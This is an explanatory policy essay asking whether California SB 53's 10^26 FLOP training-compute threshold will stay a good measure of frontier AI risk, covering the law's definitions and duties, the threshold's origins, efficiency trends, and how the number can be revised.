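# Will California SB 53's 10^26 FLOP threshold go out of date?

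## What does the 10^26 threshold cover, and where did it come from?

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers the AI models that take the most computing to build, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that train such models must publish information about them, report serious safety incidents to the state and leave employees free to report dangers. Critics expect the threshold to become a worse measure of danger, because better methods reach the same ability with less computing and rising budgets push more models above it. Defenders consider it the best first filter available, and they point out that the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

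### Counting operations

The threshold is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one basic calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in floating-point format, which can represent fractions. Training a language model consists almost entirely of these calculations. The training program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), has it predict the next one, and then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes.

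Nobody tallies them one at a time. The common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the program works backward through the model to find the right adjustments. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would need 0.96 × 10^26, just under the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

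The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate implies that it was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The threshold is a total number of operations, though people often mistake it for a speed. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by KSL, gave the figure as operations per second. No computer comes anywhere near that speed. An enormous cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40 percent of the maximum, it would need about a month.

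### Who falls under the law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts from the foundation model, meaning an AI model with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. Three definitions rest on it:

- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations."
- A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet that specification. "Person" here includes companies.
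- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

A company comes under SB 53 when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, months before any frontier model exists. Integer operations count too, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The revenue test counts all of a company's income, even if none of it comes from AI.

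A developer that passes only the compute threshold has fairly light duties. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of the requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests. Many of these requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

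| Every frontier developer must | A large frontier developer must also |
|---|---|
| publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions) | add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| report critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | send that office regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models |
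| make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing that risk |
| refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | run an internal channel for anonymous reports |

### Whose compute counts?

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning afterwards. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also interprets the provision as a cumulative total.

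California could have chosen a narrower count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only the large original run, known as pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws linking compute to ability describe that run, and that regulators would not have to measure compute again after every round of fine-tuning. California also counts the later stages, which is harder to administer but prevents developers from staying under the threshold by moving work out of pre-training.

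The cumulative count raises a problem when one company fine-tunes another's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, the statute seems to count the compute the first company used toward the second company's total. Curl also shows why either counting or excluding that compute causes trouble.

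If a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original, the law may cover companies that nobody had in mind. Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it qualifies, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used. If the original compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build products on open-weight models with abilities at or near the frontier without having any obligations under the law. Curl would count the cumulative compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development.

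The act's wording supports the first reading less than Curl suggests. Its definition of a frontier model adds fine-tuning to "the original training run", without specifying who must have carried out that run. But its definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use." Airbnb would have used only the compute for its own fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP. On that reading, the modified Qwen could be a frontier model without Airbnb being a frontier developer. The duties fall on developers, so Airbnb would have none, though a court could decide otherwise.

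SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, had a clearer rule for fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the work. SB 53 has no such rule. The omission matters only when the base model is above the threshold or close to it. Epoch AI puts the training compute of an older model, Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 operations, about a thirteenth of the threshold, so fine-tuning it would raise no question on either reading.

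### How 10^26 became the number

The idea of a compute threshold is older than the California bills. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), an early proposal for licensing and oversight of advanced models, suggested "some very large amount of computational resources" as an initial way to identify them. That definition included no figure, and the paper conceded that it was too imprecise for regulatory use.

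The figure came three months later, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. Under its text (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce was to define which models the duty covered and update that definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes, the threshold was 10^23.

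The 10^26 threshold began as a stopgap in a reporting rule, and its drafters did not treat it as the right level for every kind of danger. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called it arbitrary at the time. It did have some logic, because it exempted every model then on the market and would apply only to later ones. No model had yet reached it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had taken about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of the threshold. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put the cost of a training run at roughly $100 million for 10^26 and $10 million for 10^25, the European Union's lower threshold. He wrote that many companies had spent $10 million on a single run, but very few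 had probably spent $100 million.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the 10^26 threshold in California in February 2024 with SB 1047. An early version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, also included an alternative test that could cover other models. By July, a cost requirement had replaced that test, so a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the compute figure matched Biden's. In an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Wiener defended the figure as a clear way to exempt models that existing tests had shown to be incapable of critical harm. That is a good reason for not setting the threshold lower in 2024, but it depends on tests of the models that existed then and does not establish that models become dangerous at 10^26.

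Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and the threshold was central to his objection. Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not address where a system was used or whether it handled critical decisions or sensitive data, and he insisted that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

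He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead work on an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), their working group's final report, was published in June 2025. It did not endorse a particular bill or threshold value. It described thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to provide a way to change them, including by replacing compute with another measure.

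Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but changed most of the other provisions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to take reasonable care against critical harm and to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It also replaced the $100 million cost test with a revenue test for developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. In a California Legislature floor analysis, Wiener defended the bill's scope by arguing that it covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

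Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, with the compute figure he had criticized still in it. His objection still applied, and the act includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. SB 53 covers even fewer specialized models than Biden's order did, because it has no lower threshold for biology and applies only to models with general output. A model built solely to design proteins would probably be exempt at any amount of compute. But a misplaced threshold would burden a harmless developer much less than under the vetoed bill, because it would trigger a published report rather than audits and liability.

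President Trump rescinded Biden's order, the source of the threshold, in January 2025. But the Center for Data Innovation reports that New York and Illinois have adopted California's threshold, and a draft federal bill also contains it.

### The first models over the line

The industry had already crossed the threshold by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

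Brookings' explainer *What is California's AI safety law?*, which appeared after the signing, wrongly says that no current foundation model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and even GPT-4 had come within a factor of five in 2023. The claim that no model met the threshold was accurate until early 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), from the month of Grok 3's release, still reported no known model above it. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as subject to the law. If no model met the threshold, that count could be right only if each company had already begun training one that would.

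Developers seldom publish their training compute, so all these figures are outside estimates, some much firmer than others. Epoch AI classes the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision, and the model would fall below the threshold only if that estimate were more than four times too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

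## Does training compute still track risk as algorithms improve?

A fixed threshold can become too high or too low over time, depending on its purpose. If it is meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, it has to fall, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for that ability every year. If it is meant to cover only frontier models, the few most advanced at any given time, it has to rise as the largest training runs grow, or it will also cover models far behind the frontier.

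Section 22757.14 of SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes that keep "frontier model" applying to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a broader reason for the yearly review, which was to keep the bill responsive to technological advances. Better algorithms are as much an advance as bigger training runs. The duties that follow from the definition concern catastrophic risk, which depends on what a model can do and not on its rank among other models, so a review that looked only at the frontier would miss risks from capable models behind it.

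### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a model gains per unit of training compute. If it improves by a factor of g each year, and a model needs C operations today, then after t years a developer can match that model with:

compute needed = C ÷ g^t

The table starts from a model that needs exactly 10^26 operations in December 2026.

| Efficiency gain | Compute for equal ability after one year | After two years |
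|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (about 1.7× a year) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× a year | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60× a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

By the end of 2028, matching that model could take a third of the threshold compute or less than a three-thousandth of it. The estimates differ this much because the rates behind them come from very different measurements.

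Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives the slowest estimate, with the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halving every 16 months. It warns that an unchanged threshold will miss powerful models trained with less compute while still flagging older, inefficient ones. The 16-month figure matches a 2020 OpenAI study by Hernandez and Brown, but that study measured the compute needed to equal a 2012 image classifier, and image classifiers of the 2010s are a poor guide to language models in 2026.

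The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about a factor of three a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using models. But the 2024 study left out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

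Its lead author, Anson Ho, has since given a higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Developers rarely disclose their compute, benchmarks stop being useful once models master them, and published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting that assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

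The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold across these lines. The weighted average is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title, and the median is 16-fold.

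That 30,000-fold line starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. Scher's overall judgment is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 200-fold. A critic who called the method unreliable still thought threefold was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

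Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, including when developers learn from the model that got there first. Other researchers measure how far better algorithms advance the frontier, and some of them exclude models that learned from stronger ones. Catch-up matters more for a legal threshold because a copied ability is as dangerous as the original. Threefold a year therefore looks too low. The 60-fold estimate relies on a few unusual data points, and the authors' own overall judgments of 10-fold and 20-fold are more reasonable for planning. At 10-fold a year, in two years a developer could match a model that only just qualifies today using a hundredth of the threshold compute.

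### Do the gains depend on scale?

If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that this is odd, because the two designs are not that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain, and the rest may depend on the size of the training run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models without particular innovations to measure how much each one contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times, and others in the literature for a further factor of less than 10, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

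Much of the remainder came from changes that save more compute in bigger runs. Switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the basis of current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23, which is a thousandth of SB 53's threshold.

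If the pattern holds at that scale, no single yearly rate of efficiency gains fits every size of model. The savings would be greatest for the large models SB 53 covers, and a developer limited to small runs would get less from the same ideas. Efficiency gains would also slow if training budgets stopped growing.

Research on algorithmic improvements seems to need little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with hardware equal to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, so the total compute used, including on failed experiments, was higher.

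The threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency rises. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency rate as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. Defenders can also use better models, such as to find and fix software flaws, and societies can learn to cope with abilities that were once alarming. A given level of ability may therefore carry less risk in 2028 than it does now.

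### The crowd above the line

The aim of covering only frontier models is a reason to raise the threshold, because more and more models are passing 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and drew simulated models from that distribution. In the central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows 18 percent a year. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after the data centers already under construction, gives about 10 models above the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030. An aggressive scenario gives about 80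 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

These counts are probably low for SB 53's purposes. They include only notable models, and they treat variants built on one base model as a single model, so DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count once. But SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Existing models are also hard to count. Epoch AI finds candidates above 10^25 operations by looking for models that score as well as those known to exceed that level, and then estimates their compute, so its count partly reflects ability.

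Growth in the largest training runs shows little sign of stopping. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projected that, if trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These are company-wide figures and don't show the size of any single training run, but they are hard to reconcile with the leveling-off in the conservative scenario.

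If frontier training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold that kept its distance from the frontier would have to rise from 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. A threshold that tracked a fixed level of ability would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period, even if the compute needed to reach that level fell only threefold a year. The first threshold would be about 190 times the second. Lowering the threshold to near 10^25 would also bring in many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

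The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover about 200. That objection is fair if the law is meant to cover only frontier models, but much weaker if it is meant to cover any model that could be dangerous. A developer that uses 10^26 operations in 2030 will have better algorithms than xAI had in 2025, and will probably get a more capable model than Grok 3. If Grok 3 warranted a public report, so would most of the 200, unless experience had shown by then that such models were safe.

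Falling costs are the better reason to raise the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the computing for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and that performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the cost would fall below $20 million by late 2028. Far smaller companies could then afford it, although the revenue test would exempt many of them from the heavier duties.

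### What training compute leaves out

SB 53 does not count inference compute, the operations a model performs to answer queries. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they can gain ability after training ends. Training them to do this relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which SB 53 does count.

That choice has held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. They noted in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI then focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5, and used less training compute in total than it had for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

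Counting reinforcement learning only partly closes the gap, because post-training can greatly improve a model with few operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that its gains match those from a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and a tenth as much on reinforcement learning. The total counted under the law is 5.5 × 10^25, but the model may perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 or more operations and no reinforcement learning.

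Whether inference compute makes a small model dangerous depends on how much that compute costs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that only operators of large computing clusters could carry out dangerous tasks if those tasks need a lot of inference. Scher expects cost to be a weak barrier, and cites a paper in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

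Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a wider gap between training compute and ability. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. At the same ratio, a distilled version of a model trained with 10^27 operations would take 3 × 10^25, well under the threshold. A preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data in its compute total. SB 53's list of what counts does not mention it, so the stronger model's compute probably doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. New York's law at first covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that legislators removed the provision in March 2026.

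Capable models below the threshold already exist. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for Governor Newsom, listed eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 30 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on.

A later DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, is a stronger example. Released in September 2025, it took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, a 26th of the threshold, and scores 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in Scher's data. Grok 3, released seven months earlier, used about 120 times the compute and scores between 45 and 50, yet only Grok 3 counts as a frontier model under SB 53. Some of DeepSeek's lead may reflect inference compute, because the index uses each model's highest reasoning setting,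 and newer models are also more likely to be tuned to benchmarks. The index also measures general capability rather than danger. Still, these caveats would have to explain a lot for Grok 3 to rank above DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as training compute implies it should.

### Can a filter work if the model never reaches it?

Sara Hooker argued against this kind of rule in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questioning whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk at all and warning that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

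In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler concede much of this. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tend to mean more ability, which tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They reply that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter. Developers can calculate training compute before a run, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. The filter sets aside the great majority of models, and closer examination of the rest determines what precautions they need. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also use compute as an initial filter. They call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would base safety measures on tests of what a model can do.

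This addresses the complaint about harmless models above the line, since closer examination can clear them and a false alarm under SB 53 mostly means paperwork. But dangerous models below the line remain a problem, because nothing later in the process corrects that mistake. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a high threshold may miss risky models. They suggest that regulators could add a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements in post-training, and they expect other laws to cover some low-compute dangers. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but the DeepSeek comparison suggests that it can weaken a lot within a year.

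If training compute stops tracking risk, SB 53 has few other provisions to rely on. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, and it places no duties on a developer that has never started a training run meant to pass 10^26 FLOP.

The filter argument holds for the first model to reach a dangerous ability, provided that such abilities appear first in the largest training runs. That has been the usual pattern, though GPT-5 is a reason for caution. The state then gets a warning before models trained with less compute catch up, and the length of that warning depends on how far the first model was above the threshold. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, an ability that first takes 4.6 × 10^26 operations, as Grok 3 did, can be reached below the threshold after about eight months. An ability that first takes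 10^28 operations can be reached there after two years. Growth in training compute therefore lengthens the warning, even as it puts more models over the threshold. Raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs would shorten the warning again.

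## Who can change the threshold, and is a yearly recommendation enough?

The California Department of Technology advises the Legislature on the 10^26 figure every year, but only a new statute can change it. Both houses must pass a bill, and the governor must sign it or let it become law.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published on Public.law, requires the department to assess recent evidence that bears on the law's purposes, then report to the Legislature on whether and how to change any of the three definitions that set the law's scope (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). The department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, along with similar thresholds elsewhere and practical matters such as how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it. The first report is due by January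 1, 2027, and another is due every year after that.

The department may recommend no change. The section doesn't require the Legislature to hold a hearing, vote or reply. If legislators do nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26 indefinitely.

Some summaries of the law overstate the department's power. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the department must "update the law to ensure it adapts to the times." The Future of Privacy Forum correctly says that the Legislature must adopt any update.

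Commentators also describe the review's purpose differently. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a remedy for "scope creep" as more developers cross the threshold, which would mean raising the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) presents it as a response to efficiency gains, which would mean lowering the threshold. The instruction to keep the definition on models "at the frontier" fits Orrick's reading better, but the department must also consider the law's wider purposes, so it could recommend either change.

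### When Washington picks the number

The department has to consider thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk, but its strongest instruction applies once a federal law or regulation adopts a definition. The department then "shall align" with that definition, to the extent that this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

If Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk that covered only models above 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend that threshold unless it found it inconsistent with SB 53's purposes. If the Legislature agreed, California's law would no longer cover models between 10^26 and 10^27, including Grok 3. Congress might have chosen 10^27 for its own reasons, such as a small federal agency's workload or a compromise to win votes. The department has to take the European Union's 10^25 threshold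 into account, but it doesn't have to recommend it.

The clause governs only the department's advice, so the Legislature can still reject the federal figure. It applies only to a definition in an adopted law or regulation, which excludes guidance, draft bills and probably executive orders. The department could also use the exception for SB 53's purposes to object that a threshold of 10^27 would leave too many capable models without public risk reports. The section doesn't specify how large a conflict with those purposes would justify departing from the federal definition.

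There is a practical case for shared definitions. The Reason Foundation warns that compliance will become harder if five or ten more states adopt their own, and recommends that states follow the same national and international standards. But a shared number can also remain in use after the rule it came from is gone, as 10^26 did after President Biden's executive order was revoked.

### How the power to change it shrank

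Earlier versions of California's rules would have let a state office change the number by regulation, without a new statute.

Published accounts differ on whether SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, let regulators update its threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*), wrote that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a Board of Frontier Models with a role in updating the bill's scope by regulation.

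The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), supports the committee. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, updating both the main compute threshold and the separate one for fine-tuning. The regulations would have needed the nine-member board's approval to take effect. The inflation adjustment that Arnold and Bernardo mention applied only to the bill's dollar amounts.

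SB 1047 also gave the agency a different target for the updated thresholds, which had to identify models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause such harm. It could therefore have lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, even to cover models well behind the frontier.

Lowering the compute threshold might not have covered any more models, because a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that requirement. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, as Heim and Koessler estimated, a developer could buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations for $100 million. On their price trend, the same amount would buy more than 5 × 10^26 by late 2028. On these figures, even if the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25, every model between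 the new threshold and the old one would have cost too little to be covered.

SB 53 at first let the Attorney General change the threshold. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General could replace that definition by regulation and revise it every year. Without such a regulation, the 10^26 figure would stay in force.

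Under the draft, the Attorney General could not have extended the definition to less well-resourced developers, or to those significantly behind the frontier, without a further statute. If such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal. The definition could therefore have been changed quickly to cover a leading company that had learned to train with less compute, but not a small company that had copied a leader's abilities. Under Section 22757.14, the department has no comparable duty to report promptly on risks outside the definition.

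The September 2025 amendments replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the department. The committee's September analysis lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping mandatory audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

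The final version widened the review in one respect. SB 1047 let the agency update compute figures but not replace compute with another measure. According to the September analysis, the Department of Technology may recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as new values for compute or revenue. This follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues.

### What the delay costs

An ordinary California statute normally takes effect on the January 1 after the governor signs it, as SB 53 did. If the department recommends a new threshold by January 1, 2027, and the Legislature adopts it that year, the change would normally apply from January 1, 2028. This delay makes it hard to defend the claim, in a Lawfare article, that the yearly recommendation is a feedback loop that lets the law adapt promptly. An urgency statute could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

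The department stopped taking public input for its first report on June 1, 2026, nineteen months before that likely effective date. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability will fall almost sixfold if it falls threefold a year, or about 38-fold if it falls tenfold a year. The largest training runs, growing 4.6-fold a year, would become about 11 times larger. The department can allow for these trends, but the rates are so uncertain that its recommended threshold could easily be several times too high or too low.

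A slow process for changing the threshold has advantages. Lowering it can impose duties, backed by civil penalties, on companies that had none, and there is a good argument that elected legislators should make that decision. Training runs can also last for months, so developers need to know before starting one which rules will apply. Arnold and Bernardo accept that frequent updates can create uncertainty and that an agency might stretch a law far beyond its original purpose. They think lawmakers can limit both problems by setting a review schedule, stating the law's purpose and specifying the evidence an agency must consider.

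SB 53 already has a yearly review schedule, stated aims and a duty to take outside input, but it gives no one the authority to act on the results. Arnold and Bernardo wanted thresholds that officials could update "quickly, regularly, and easily", and a way to make urgent changes between scheduled reviews. The Center for Data Innovation similarly complains that the law requires only reassessment. Orrick calls the act "designed to evolve" but sees "no guarantee" that its thresholds will keep up.

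The Reason Foundation expects the threshold to need repeated updates and doubts that the department can persuade the Legislature each time. That doubt has some basis, since nineteen months and a veto separated the introduction of SB 1047 from the signing of SB 53. A bill that changed one number would be much simpler, but it would reopen the argument over who should be covered, and the affected companies would have reason to lobby.

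A yearly recommendation is too slow for bringing efficient, dangerous models under SB 53, though it is tolerable for keeping older, harmless ones out. If the Legislature lowers the threshold a year late, a developer with a dangerous model may have no duties under the law at all during that year. A similar delay in raising the threshold means that some developers publish reports nobody needed.

### Faster ways to move a threshold

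Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, a regulation the Commission writes under authority from the original law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting, but neither has to pass a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in March 2025, seven months after the AI Act came into force.

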